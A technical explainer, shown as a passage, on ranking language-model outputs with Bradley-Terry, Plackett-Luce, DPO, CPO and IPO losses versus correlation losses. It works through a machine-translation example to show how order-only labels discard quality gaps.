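# Ranking model outputs with Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce losses or with correlation losses

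## Outputs, quality scores and the two kinds of label

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Preference training adjusts the model to give more probability to its good outputs and less to its bad ones. People or programs supply labels that indicate which outputs are good. A loss combines these labels with the model's probabilities into a single number, and training changes the model's parameters to reduce that number.

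The usual losses come from two statistical models of choice, the Bradley-Terry model for pairs and the Plackett-Luce model for rankings. Both require only the order of the outputs. But many labels begin as numbers, such as 90 out of 100 for one translation and 60 for another, and converting them to an order discards the 30-point gap. Some researchers add the gap to the usual losses. Others instead maximise the Pearson correlation between the model's log-probabilities and the quality scores. This correlation measures how closely two lists of numbers follow a straight line. Machine translation is a natural place to compare the two approaches, because translation researchers have collected graded scores for years.

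### The log-likelihood of an output

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, conditional on the prompt x and on the tokens already in place. The probability of a complete output y is the product of these step probabilities, a factorisation that Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives for modern language models in general. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

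$$z(y \mid x) = \log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The sum z is the log-likelihood of the output, and T is its number of tokens. An output of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25 has probability 0.1 and log-likelihood −2.30. Log-likelihoods are never positive, and values closer to zero mean more likely outputs. Extra tokens can only lower the sum, so long outputs tend to have low log-likelihoods regardless of quality. Many researchers therefore divide z by T and use the average per token, which is −0.77 in this example.

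To make better outputs more likely, training changes the parameters so that z rises for good outputs relative to worse outputs for the same prompt. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of each token in one target output, but it uses no examples of what to avoid. A preference loss compares outputs, so the bad ones also influence the parameters. The k outputs sampled for one prompt form a group, and the loss compares outputs only within a group. Otherwise, a mediocre translation of an easy sentence would rank above an excellent translation of a hard one.

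Even a well-trained model often fails to rank its own outputs properly. In *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs*, Wu, Lei and Monz (2025) describe the "beam search curse", in which a more thorough search for the most probable translation can produce a worse one. They attribute it to the generally low correlation between likelihood and quality above a certain likelihood, which Ott and colleagues reported in 2018. One remedy is to leave the model unchanged, sample many translations and use a separate quality metric to pick the best. This takes a lot of computation. The top system in the 2024 competition at WMT, the yearly machine translation conference, drew 100 samples per prompt from a model with 70 billion parameters. Training the model to rank its outputs better moves that computation from every use of the model to a single training run.

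The model score, written s, is the number a given loss ranks outputs by. Some losses use z itself, others use a scaled comparison with an older copy of the model, and reward models produce their own score.

### Where the labels come from

A label is either order-only, recording which output is better, or graded, giving each output a numerical quality score q. Each source below yields one kind or a mixture of both.

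The simplest source of preference data is a person who reads two outputs and picks the better one. People find this much easier than writing a good answer, which Lambert counts among the main reasons preference data works so well. The label records only which output the person preferred, so it would be the same whether both were excellent or both were wrong. A person can also rank several outputs.

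Raters often record how strongly they prefer one response, as well as which one they prefer. One common five-point scale runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Some early work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint for a tie. Lambert notes that the researchers in that work reduced the answers to a binary signal before training a reward model, which discarded the strength of each preference.

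Ratings grade one output at a time. A rater might give 5 to a correct, clear and notably helpful answer and 1 to an incorrect or unhelpful one. Translation researchers use finer instruments:

- Direct assessment asks a rater for a score out of 100.
- Multidimensional quality metrics, or MQM, asks an annotator to mark individual errors and computes the score from them. In the version that Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, used, a major error costs as much as five minor ones and a critical error as much as ten, relative to the length of the sentence.
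- Human-mediated translation edit rate, or HTER, measures how much editing a person needed to repair the translation.

Wu and colleagues regard MQM scores as more reliable than direct assessments, since expert translators produce the former and crowd workers the latter.

Human labels cost money, so most training at scale relies on a reward model, which is trained to imitate human judgments. It takes a prompt and an output and returns one number. Reward models usually learn from pairwise choices, so their scores look like graded ratings even though the labels only give an order. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, because adding 10 to every score leaves every predicted choice unchanged.

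Translation metrics usually start from graded labels instead. COMET takes the source sentence, the translation and a reference (a human translation of the same source) and predicts a human score. Two of the three versions in the original paper minimise the squared error between predicted and actual scores, one for MQM and one for HTER. The third, COMET-RANK, trains only on pairs of better and worse translations, with a loss that places the better one closer to the source and the reference. COMET-RANK agreed with human judgements better than both score-predicting versions on seven of eight language pairs with English as the source. This seems to be only weak evidence in favour of order-only labels, because the test consisted of better/worse pairs, the kind of data COMET-RANK had trained on. The other versions had also trained on different corpora, one of them with only 12,000 examples.

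CometKiwi does the same job without a reference, which makes it useful for training, where new outputs appear constantly and writing references for them would take too long. In *CometKiwi*, Rei, Treviso and colleagues (2022) first trained their models on 657,000 translations with direct assessments, then adapted them to data without references, using squared error on the sentence score and, in some versions, an additional loss on word-level errors. Although the training targets were scores, the shared task that evaluated the system mainly measured ranking. The winning entry reached a Spearman correlation (a measure of agreement between two rankings) of 0.572 with direct assessments, which leaves plenty of disagreement with humans, even over which translation is better. *Scaling up COMETKIWI* (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2023) reported gains of up to 10 Spearman points over that system.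 Wu and colleagues use the largest 2023 version, CometKiwi-XXL, as their default source of quality scores.

### Four translations with two sets of scores

Suppose a model produces four translations, y1 to y4, of one sentence. The table gives the model's log-likelihoods and two alternative sets of quality scores, A and B.

| Translation | Scores A | Scores B | Log-likelihood z |
|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 90 | 90 | −1.0 |
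| y2 | 88 | 62 | −0.8 |
| y3 | 60 | 60 | −1.2 |
| y4 | 30 | 30 | −2.0 |

The z values are averages per token, for four translations of equal length. (As totals for whole outputs they would imply probabilities that add up to about 1.25, which no model can assign.)

Scores A and B put the translations in the same order and differ only in the score of y2. Under A, y2 is nearly as good as y1, the best translation, while under B it is barely better than y3. The model gives its highest likelihood to y2, so it ranks one pair, y1 and y2, in the wrong order. A user who receives y2 instead of y1 gets a translation that scores 2 points lower under A and 28 points lower under B.

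Should training treat A and B alike?

### What the conversion to order throws away

A group of k scores with no ties yields k(k−1)/2 pairs. Four translations give six pairs, and the sixteen samples per prompt that Wu and colleagues collect would give 120. Sorting the scores gives the equivalent ranking. A and B produce the same six pairs and the same ranking, y1 > y2 > y3 > y4, so a training procedure that uses only those labels treats A and B identically.

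The ranking leaves out how far apart the scores are and how high they are overall. Scores of 30, 28, 20 and 10 would give the same ranking for four translations that are all poor.

Practitioners rarely keep every pair. A simple method, which Lambert describes for the UltraFeedback dataset, pairs the highest-rated output with a random lower-rated one. In the example, y1 beats whichever of y2, y3 or y4 is drawn, and A and B are again indistinguishable.

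WMT's recipe, by contrast, keeps different pairs under A and B. When raters have supplied only a few direct assessments per sentence, researchers commonly convert the scores into better/worse pairs, and Rei and colleagues explain that the WMT metrics task leaves out any pair whose scores differ by 25 points or less. Under A, this removes y1 against y2, which has a gap of 2 points. Under B, that pair has a gap of 28 and stays, while y2 against y3 is removed. Five pairs remain in each set. Their labels record only order, but the size of the gap determined which pairs were kept. This is sensible if small differences are mostly noise. It also means that a dataset of bare preferences may already contain some information about distance, because pairs with small gaps may have been left out.

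### Ordinal and interval scales

Whether the conversion loses any real information depends on what the numbers represented. The standard terms for this come from the psychologist S. S. Stevens's *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), which distinguishes four types of scale. Two of them matter here.

On an ordinal scale, only the order of the values is meaningful. Finishing positions in a race are ordinal, since the winner may finish one second ahead of the runner-up, and the runner-up a minute ahead of third place. On an interval scale, the differences between values are meaningful too. Temperature in Celsius is the usual example, since the step from 15 to 25 degrees is twice the step from 17 to 22. Neither scale needs a meaningful zero, so 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10.

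Scale types can be defined more precisely by which transformations of the numbers are legitimate. Converting a length from inches to centimetres is legitimate, for example. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) explains Stevens's principle that one should use only statistics that stay the same under legitimate transformations. Any transformation that preserves strict order is legitimate for an ordinal scale, but an interval scale allows only those of the form q → aq + b, with a > 0.

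Replacing 88 with 62 and leaving the other scores alone preserves the order of the four translations. If quality scores are ordinal, A and B therefore contain the same information, and a training method that treats them differently is responding to an arbitrary choice of numbers. If the scores are interval, A and B conflict, because the only transformation aq + b that keeps 90 at 90 and 30 at 30 leaves every other score unchanged, including 88.

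### Pearson, Spearman and Kendall

Three correlation coefficients recur throughout this literature, both as goals for training and as tests of metrics. Each runs from −1 to 1. Pearson's r compares the values themselves:

$$r = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} (z_i - \bar z)(q_i - \bar q)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{k} (z_i - \bar z)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{k} (q_i - \bar q)^2}}$$

The bars denote averages over the group. The coefficient equals 1 exactly when the points (z, q) lie on a rising straight line. Shifting either list or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change r, and these are the transformations that an interval scale permits. So r depends on the relative spacing of the scores but, again, not on their overall level.

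Spearman's ρ replaces every value with its rank and computes Pearson's r on the ranks. Kendall's τ counts pairs. A pair is concordant if both lists put it in the same order and discordant if they disagree, and without ties

$$\tau = \frac{\text{concordant} - \text{discordant}}{\text{concordant} + \text{discordant}}$$

The WMT metrics task uses a version of this formula that counts a pair as discordant if the metric gives both translations the same score. Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ stay the same under any transformation that preserves strict order, so they suit ordinal scales.

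In the example, the model orders five pairs correctly and one incorrectly. Kendall's τ is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67, and Spearman's ρ is 0.8, with both A and B. Pearson's r is higher with A because both the model and A place y1 and y2 close together.

### Three answers

The first position is to train on order alone, which treats A and B the same, because people and metrics are more reliable about which output is better than about how much better it is.

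Supporters of order plus margins still compare outputs, but they adjust each comparison according to the quality gap, so putting y1 and y2 in the wrong order matters more under B than under A.

Supporters of correlation losses, including Wu and colleagues, object that nearly all methods based on Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce do not use the values of the scores. They instead train the log-likelihoods to match the relative spacing of the scores across the whole group, which puts y2 close to y1 under A and close to y3 under B.

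## Learning from order alone: the Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce models

Training on order alone requires a rule that connects a model's numerical scores to labels that are only comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model is such a rule for pairs. Ernst Zermelo studied it in the 1920s, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952, and the Elo ratings of chess players use the same formula.

Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce both treat a comparison as a noisy event in which the better item wins more often the further ahead it is, so distances matter in both models. The usual training losses still give the same result for score sets A and B because the labels record only the order of the items.

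### From noisy judgements to a win probability

Give each output i a fixed score s, and suppose that a rater perceives it with some error:

$$U_i = s_i + \varepsilon_i$$

The rater prefers the output with the higher U. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one interpretation of this for language models. An annotator is drawn at random, and their personal biases supply the errors. Each annotator's choice is deterministic, and the randomness comes from which annotator is judging.

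The Bradley-Terry model follows if the errors are independent and have a Gumbel distribution, for which P(ε ≤ t) = exp(−e^(−t)). This is a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right, and its appeal is mostly algebraic. Let T = e^(−U), so that a high perceived score means a small T. Then

$$P(T_i > t) = P(U_i < -\log t) = \exp(-e^{s_i}\, t)$$

This is the distribution of the waiting time for an alarm clock that rings at random, at an average rate of e^(s) rings per unit of time. The rater prefers the output whose clock rings first. When two such clocks run side by side, the chance that a given one rings first is its share of the total rate:

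$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_1 - s_2)}} = \sigma(s_1 - s_2)$$

Here σ is the logistic function. With a gap of 0, each output wins half the time. The better output wins 73% of the time with a gap of 1 and 95% with a gap of 3.

If the errors are Gaussian instead, the result is the Thurstone model, whose curve looks much the same. Sun and colleagues attribute the preference for Bradley-Terry to its better empirical fit and convenient mathematics. The spread of the errors also sets the unit of the scores. If the spread doubled, a score gap of 2 would give the same win probability that a gap of 1 gives now.

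### Rankings as repeated choice

The same clocks produce a ranking. Simply list the outputs in the order in which their clocks ring. The chance that a given output comes first is its share of the total rate of all k clocks. These clocks have no memory, so once the first has rung, the others start a fresh race among themselves. The rater in effect chooses the best output, then the best of those that remain, and so on. Writing s₍ᵢ₎ for the score of the output in i-th place, the probability of the whole ranking is

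$$P(\text{ranking}) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{e^{s_{(i)}}}{\sum_{j=i}^{k} e^{s_{(j)}}}$$

This is the Plackett-Luce model. The last factor is always 1, because only one output is left. With two outputs, the formula reduces to its first factor, which is the Bradley-Terry probability. In a longer list, the probability that one output ranks above another is also the Bradley-Terry probability, because the other clocks don't affect which of these two rings first.

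### What the models assume

Each output gets a single score, which has to reflect everything a rater might care about, such as accuracy, tone and length, and stays the same in every comparison. Only the differences between scores matter, as in a reward model, so adding the same amount to every output's score does not change the predictions. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that this amount can vary from prompt to prompt.

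One score per output also rules out cycles. If y1 usually beats y2 and y2 usually beats y3, then y1 must beat y3 at least as often as in the more lopsided of those two comparisons. Statisticians call this strong stochastic transitivity. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, built a small example that violates it. Option 1 beats option 2 in 99% of comparisons, option 2 beats option 3 in 75%, and option 3 beats option 1 in 75%. Option 4 beats each of the others in 75%, yet DPO, a Bradley-Terry method described below, settled on option 1 when its pull towards the starting model was weak. Option 1's near-certain wins over option 2 outweighed the other results. No set of four scores reproduces these win rates, so a Bradley-Terry fit can only approximate them.

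Plackett-Luce also assumes independence from irrelevant alternatives, which means that the odds between two outputs stay the same whatever else is in the group. Near-duplicates violate this assumption. If two different translations are equally good, each comes first half the time. If we then add a copy of one that differs by a comma, all three have equal scores, and Plackett-Luce gives each a one-in-three chance of coming first. But the raters who preferred the uncopied translation have no reason to change their minds, so it should still come first half the time. Repeated samples from one model for the same prompt are often near-copies of each other.

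Finally, the judgements have to be independent. A rater's error on one output must not predict the error on the next, and each label must come from a new judgement. A ranking of four outputs implies six pairs, but treating those pairs as separate judgements in a Bradley-Terry loss counts the same rater's opinion several times. Plackett-Luce avoids this by treating the ranking as one event.

### The losses and their gradients

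Training looks for the scores that make the observed labels most probable, or equivalently for those that minimise the negative logarithm of that probability. For a preferred output w and a rejected output l, the Bradley-Terry loss is

$$L_{BT} = -\log \sigma(s_w - s_l) = \log\left(1 + e^{-(s_w - s_l)}\right)$$

and its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L_{BT}}{\partial s_w} = -\sigma(s_l - s_w), \qquad \frac{\partial L_{BT}}{\partial s_l} = \sigma(s_l - s_w)$$

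Each gradient descent step raises the preferred score and lowers the rejected score by the same amount, which is proportional to the probability that the current scores assign to the wrong outcome.

The Plackett-Luce loss has one term for each round of choice:

$$L_{PL} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \left[ \log \sum_{j=i}^{k} e^{s_{(j)}} - s_{(i)} \right]$$

For the output in m-th place, the derivative is

$$\frac{\partial L_{PL}}{\partial s_{(m)}} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{e^{s_{(m)}}}{\sum_{j=i}^{k} e^{s_{(j)}}} - 1$$

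The sum is the output's expected number of wins over the rounds in which it was still available, and the −1 stands for the one round it won. If the expected number is more than 1, training lowers the output's score.

With the log-likelihoods of the four translations as scores (s = z), y1 has a probability of 0.29 of coming first, y2 has a probability of 0.51 of coming first among the remaining three, and y3 has a probability of 0.69 of beating y4. The correct ranking therefore has a probability of about 0.10, and the loss is 2.28. If all four scores were equal, each of the 24 rankings would have the same probability and the loss would be 3.18. Per unit of step size, a gradient step raises the scores of y1 and y2 by 0.71 and 0.13, and lowers those of y3 and y4 by 0.27 and 0.57. The Bradley-Terry loss on y1 and y2 alone is 0.80.

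All of these numbers are the same for A and B. Under B, y2 is barely better than y3, but training still pushes y2 up and y3 down exactly as it does under A.

### DPO: the language model supplies the score

The losses above work for any score. In the classic form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from a separate reward model, which then guides the training of the language model. Rafailov and colleagues removed the separate model. Their method, DPO, starts from the goal that reinforcement learning usually pursues, which is to maximise

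$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\,[r(x, y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

Here r is the reward, p is the model in training and p_ref is the reference model, normally a frozen copy from before preference training. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far p has moved away from p_ref, and β sets the price of moving. The best possible p has a known form:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

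Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is a sum over every possible output, which makes it far too expensive to compute. But one can take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. The term β log Z(x) is the same for both outputs of a prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a model score that takes two passes to compute, one through each model:

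$$s(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}, \qquad L_{DPO} = -\log \sigma(s_w - s_l)$$

The gradient with respect to the model's parameters θ follows from the chain rule:

$$\nabla_\theta L_{DPO} = -\beta\, \sigma(s_l - s_w) \left[ \nabla_\theta \log p(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log p(y_l \mid x) \right]$$

The same substitution in the Plackett-Luce formula gives a DPO loss for rankings. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate when they left out the weight σ(s_l − s_w).

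The Z terms in DPO's score cancel only when both outputs are for the same prompt. Sun and colleagues argue that comparing outputs for different prompts can improve a reward model, and the Bradley-Terry formula allows such comparisons. With DPO's score, however, the difference between two unknown Z terms would remain in the loss.

DPO ranks outputs by how much their probability has changed since the reference model, which can differ from ranking them by probability. Suppose the example translations are ten tokens long, so their total log-likelihoods are −10 for y1 and −8 for y2, and the reference model gave −14 and −8. The log-ratios are then 4 and 0. With β = 0.1, the scores are 0.4 and 0, and the loss is 0.51. DPO therefore ranks y1 higher, although y2 is still 7.4 times as probable. This kind of mismatch matters if likelihood itself is meant to track quality, and Çağatan and Akgün (2025),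 in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, describe it as common with DPO.

The loss also doesn't determine the probability of either output. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that DPO constrains the ratio between the two outputs' probabilities but not each probability separately. If the log-probability of the preferred translation, y1, falls from −10 to −13 while that of y2 falls from −8 to −20, the loss improves even though y1 is now about twenty times less likely. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect some asymmetry of this kind, which is that the gradient lowers the probability of rejected outputs faster than it raises that of preferred ones.

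### CPO: dropping the reference model

Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, wanted a cheaper loss for translation. DPO keeps two models in memory and runs both of them on every output. CPO replaces the reference model with a uniform one, which gives every output the same probability, so that its terms cancel just as Z(x) did. The score becomes the log-likelihood times β. CPO then adds an ordinary fine-tuning term for the preferred output:

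$$L_{CPO} = -\log \sigma(\beta z_w - \beta z_l) - z_w$$

In this loss, z is the total over tokens. The derivative with respect to z_w is −βσ(βz_l − βz_w) − 1, while the derivative with respect to z_l is βσ(βz_l − βz_w), as in a plain Bradley-Terry loss. Because of the extra −1, training keeps raising z_w however well the pair is already ordered, which counteracts the drift that DPO permits.

Xu and colleagues justify the uniform reference with a theorem. If the reference were an ideal model whose outputs exactly followed the distribution of the preferred data, the simplified preference term would be, up to a constant, an upper bound on the DPO loss, so reducing the term would lower that bound. That ideal model is very different from the frozen copy DPO normally uses as its reference, so the theorem doesn't show that CPO approximates DPO in practice.

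Çağatan and Akgün give an arguably more natural derivation. They replace the KL penalty with a bonus of α times the entropy of the model's outputs, which rewards the model for spreading its probability widely. The optimal model is then proportional to e^(r/α), the reward equals α log p plus a term in Z(x), and Z(x) cancels as before. They use this to explain SimPO, a relative of CPO that divides the log-likelihood by length and adds a fixed margin, though they stress that neither the division nor the margin follows from the derivation. When they trained summarisation models on freshly generated outputs with the entropy bonus in place of the reference model, training often became unstable, and the bonus didn't reliably prevent it.

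Xu and colleagues also had graded scores when they trained with CPO, but they used only the order. For each source sentence, they took three translations: the human reference, one from GPT-4 and one from ALMA-13B-LoRA, the model they wanted to improve. They averaged each translation's scores from two automatic metrics, CometKiwi-XXL and XCOMET. They used the translation with the highest average as the preferred output and the one with the lowest as the rejected output, and dropped the third. They note that even the rejected translation may be very good.

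In the running example, this recipe would keep only the comparison of y1 with y4. It would leave out both the score of y2, the only one that differs between A and B, and the one pair that the model has in the wrong order.

### Why the quality gap drops out

The quality scores q are used only to sort the outputs. The label then records which output is w and which is l, or which output is in i-th place. The losses above contain the model scores and these indices, but not q. A and B produce the same indices, so they give the same loss, the same gradient and, with the same random seed, the same trained model. Order-only losses thus treat quality as an ordinal scale in Stevens's sense.

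The gradient does differ from pair to pair, but it depends on the gap between the model's current scores, not on the gap in quality. Rafailov and colleagues explain that DPO weights each example by how wrongly the model orders it. The table shows the Bradley-Terry loss for all six pairs of the example, again with s = z.

| Pair | Quality gap, A | Quality gap, B | Model's gap | Loss | Gradient weight |
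|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 over y2 | 2 | 28 | −0.2 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| y1 over y3 | 30 | 30 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| y1 over y4 | 60 | 60 | 1.0 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| y2 over y3 | 28 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| y2 over y4 | 58 | 32 | 1.2 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| y3 over y4 | 30 | 30 | 0.8 | 0.37 | 0.31 |

Under A, the pair with the smallest quality gap gets the largest weight, about twice that of the pair 60 points apart. Under B, the emphasis on y1 and y2 looks sensible only by coincidence.

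### A gap in the model is a log-odds

None of this means that comparisons can never reveal distances. Solve the Bradley-Terry formula for the gap:

$$s_1 - s_2 = \log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_2)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_2)}$$

A gap is the log-odds of winning, so it can be estimated by counting wins. Suppose many raters judge the same pair and a fraction f prefer y1. If Δ is the model's gap, the derivative of the average loss with respect to Δ is σ(Δ) − f. This is zero when the model's win probability, σ(Δ), equals f, so the fitted gap is the observed log-odds. If 55 of 100 raters prefer y1, the fitted gap is 0.20; if 95 do, it is 2.94. If raters found y1 and y2 hard to tell apart under A and easy to tell apart under B, their order-only labels would therefore reflect that difference.

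Chatbot leaderboards work in this way. Sun and colleagues cite an arena with 130 language models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, where each model took part in over 26,000 comparisons on average. In preference data for training, by contrast, each output typically appears in a single comparison, so N outputs come with N/2 labels, which is fewer than theory requires for estimating N separate scores.

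A reward model partly avoids this problem because it calculates scores from features of the text and so pools the evidence from similar outputs. A thousand noisy labels on a thousand similar pairs can be roughly as informative as a thousand labels on one pair. Sun and colleagues prove a version of this claim. If the annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model and the true reward is smooth enough, the score gaps from a suitable neural network converge to the true gaps as comparisons accumulate. Their error bound has p(1 − p) in the denominator, where p is roughly the win probability, so it is about 25 times looser for a pair at 99% than for one at 50%. When one output nearly always wins, the labels contain little information about how far ahead it is. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend comparing outputs that are fairly close in quality.

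Even a perfectly estimated log-odds measures how much raters agree, which need not match the difference in points. A typo might lower a translation's grade by only one point out of 100, yet raters might prefer an otherwise identical translation without the typo in 99 of 100 comparisons.

### What happens when the labels never vary

Recovering gaps from frequencies depends on noise, and an automatic metric has none. CometKiwi gives the same two translations the same scores every time, so the same one always wins and the fraction f is 1, whether the scores are 90 and 88 or 90 and 62. The derivative σ(Δ) − 1 is then negative for every finite gap, so training always pushes the gap wider. The loss falls from 0.0067 at a gap of 5 to 0.000045 at a gap of 10, but it never reaches a minimum. With both A and B, all six gaps in the example therefore grow without bound.

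A single human label per pair has a similar effect on any model flexible enough to fit each pair separately. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give the example of a pair whose true win rate is 80%. With only a few labels, the preferred output may well win every time (the chance is 51% with three labels). The best fit then puts an infinite gap between the two outputs' scores, although the true gap, the log-odds of an 80% win rate, is 1.39.

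DPO's pull towards the reference model does not prevent this. If the gap in reward is infinite, the formula for the optimal model gives the rejected output a probability of zero for any positive β. In a toy experiment, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues gave DPO three options and one label for each pair, with labels that formed a consistent order. DPO put all its probability on the top option at every penalty strength they tried. They think ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback is less affected because it trains a separate reward model, which DPO lacks, and in practice that model underfits such labels, so the gaps in reward stay finite.

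Their remedy, IPO, replaces the logistic loss with a squared error that has a finite target. With τ as the strength of the penalty, it minimises

$$\left( \log \frac{p(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{p(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau} \right)^2$$

Suppose raters always prefer the same one of two options, and the reference model gives each option a probability of 50%. DPO raises the probability of the preferred option to 1. IPO raises it only to σ(1/(2τ)), which is 62% for τ = 1 and 51% for τ = 10, so the penalty again keeps the model close to the reference.

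IPO keeps the log-ratio gaps finite, but it doesn't recover the size of the quality gaps, because its target of 1/(2τ) is the same for every pair, whether the quality gap is 2 points or 60. If IPO trains on all six pairs of the example and any log-ratios are reachable, its loss is lowest when the log-ratios of y1 to y4 are evenly spaced at intervals of 1/(4τ), so they reflect only the ranks.

In practice DPO runs end after a limited number of steps, so the gaps stay finite there too. But their size then depends on the learning rate, the length of training and how the network shares parameters between outputs, so one shouldn't read it as a measure of quality. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) propose a way to limit over-optimization in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. They train several models on separate parts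 of the data and combine them pessimistically, so the result favours outputs on which the models agree.

### The same formula in survival analysis

The alarm clocks from the derivation have a counterpart in medical statistics. Nagpal (2025), in *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities*, shows that the Plackett-Luce likelihood is the partial likelihood of the Cox proportional-hazards model, a standard tool for studying survival times since 1972. A hazard is the rate at which an event, such as death, happens to people who have so far escaped it. Cox's model gives person i the hazard

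$$\lambda_i(t) = \lambda_0(t)\, e^{s_i}$$

The baseline λ₀(t) is common to everyone and may change over time in any way at all, while the multiplier e^(s) belongs to the person. When an event occurs at time t, the chance that it happens to person i and not to someone else still at risk is

$$\frac{\lambda_0(t)\, e^{s_i}}{\sum_j \lambda_0(t)\, e^{s_j}} = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The baseline cancels. Multiply these fractions over all the events, in order, and the result is the Plackett-Luce formula.

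With the baseline gone, the fit depends on the order of the events and not on their timing. To see this in the example, let each translation have its event at time 100 − q, so that the best translation comes first. Under A the events occur at times 10, 12, 40 and 70, and under B at 10, 38, 40 and 70. Cox's partial likelihood is the same for both. (The direction matters. Nagpal's text describes the event time as a utility, with higher values better, and taken literally this would build the ranking from the worst output upwards. That is a different model, with a loss of 2.46 for the example instead of 2.28.)

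Survival researchers deliberately discard the timing of events so that they can compare patients without knowing how the underlying risk changes over the years. By a parallel argument, preference training can compare outputs without knowing how a metric stretches or compresses different parts of its scale. Nagpal adds that researchers who have graded scores could also estimate the baseline, and with it the distribution of the scores.

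The identity also makes it easier to see the assumption that the ratio between two hazards stays constant over the whole range. This assumption can fail when an output that half the raters love and half hate is compared with one that everybody finds acceptable, and Nagpal warns that Plackett-Luce will probably misjudge preferences in such cases.

### The case for order

Why would anyone with graded scores want to throw the distances away? The best answer starts from what people do with a trained model. A common use is to generate several outputs and keep the one with the highest score. Squaring positive scores, taking their logarithm or replacing them with ranks would leave the winner in place. Sun and colleagues build their argument on this. They require only that the learned score ŝ and the true score r put any two outputs in the same order:

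$$(\hat s_1 - \hat s_2)(r_1 - r_2) > 0$$

They call this property order consistency. If it holds, the learned score is an increasing transformation of the true one, so the same output ranks highest under either score, however many outputs are compared. The distances between scores can't affect this choice, so a loss that tries to match them wastes part of the model's capacity. Worse, the model may learn any distortions in the rating scale.

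By this standard, even the Bradley-Terry loss is more demanding than necessary, because it is designed to estimate win probabilities accurately and selection needs only the winner. Sun and colleagues compare this to ordinary classification, where neural networks are often overconfident but still useful because they are accurate. They propose instead training a standard classifier to predict, for one output at a time, whether it won its comparison, and using the classifier's log-odds as the score. *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (2024) similarly interprets DPO as a smooth substitute for counting the pairs that the model orders correctly. Maximising that count over all pairs in a group is the same as maximising Kendall's τ.

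Sun and colleagues allow annotators to make mistakes, but assume that they choose the better output at least half the time and do so more reliably as the true gap grows. They then prove a lower bound on how often an order learned from these labels matches the true one. Their theorem requires the learned order to agree with the labels in at least a share 1 − δε of comparisons, with ε below 0.15. It also requires the annotators to be right with a probability of at least √(ε² + 1 − 3ε) + ε on all but a share κ of pairs. Under these conditions, the learned order matches the true one in at least a share 1 − 4ε − κ − δ of cases.

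These conditions are severe. With ε and δ both at 0.05, the model has to match 99.75% of the labels and the annotators have to be right 97.3% of the time on nearly every pair, and this guarantees only a correct order in 75% of cases, minus κ. In Sun and colleagues' own illustration, where scores follow a bell curve, annotators label between 67% and 84% of pairs correctly, depending on their skill and on how much the outputs differ. So the theorem is more a statement of principle than a usable guarantee for human labels. It fits automatic metrics better, because a metric's labels always match its own scores, but then the "true" ranking that the model recovers is the metric's.

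The argument also requires that somebody selects the output with the top score. When a user samples from the model instead, the distances matter again. Suppose the reference model gives the four translations equal probability and no other output is possible, let the reward be q/10, and set β to 1. Under A, the optimal model produces y1 with a probability of 53% and y2 with a probability of 44%. Under B, the probabilities are 90% and 5%. The objective from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO therefore has different solutions for A and B, but DPO can distinguish the two cases only if their label frequencies differ.

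Order consistency is a property of a perfect ranking, which real models don't achieve. When a model misorders a pair, as the example model does with y1 and y2, how serious the mistake is depends on the quality gap between the two outputs.

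## Adding the size of the gap to a preference loss

An order-only loss ignores how serious a ranking mistake is. Several researchers have added the size of the quality gap to the Bradley-Terry loss or the related Plackett-Luce loss.

Methods differ in how they use the quality gap between two outputs. The gap can set the probability that training aims for, multiply the loss on a pair, replace the rater's choice between the two outputs, or serve as the value in a regression. A method can also use only the order of the gaps, from largest to smallest. This choice determines whether the trained model's scores end up a particular distance apart. For a better output w and a worse output l for the same prompt, let m = q_w − q_l be the quality gap and Δ = s_w − s_l the gap between the model's scores.

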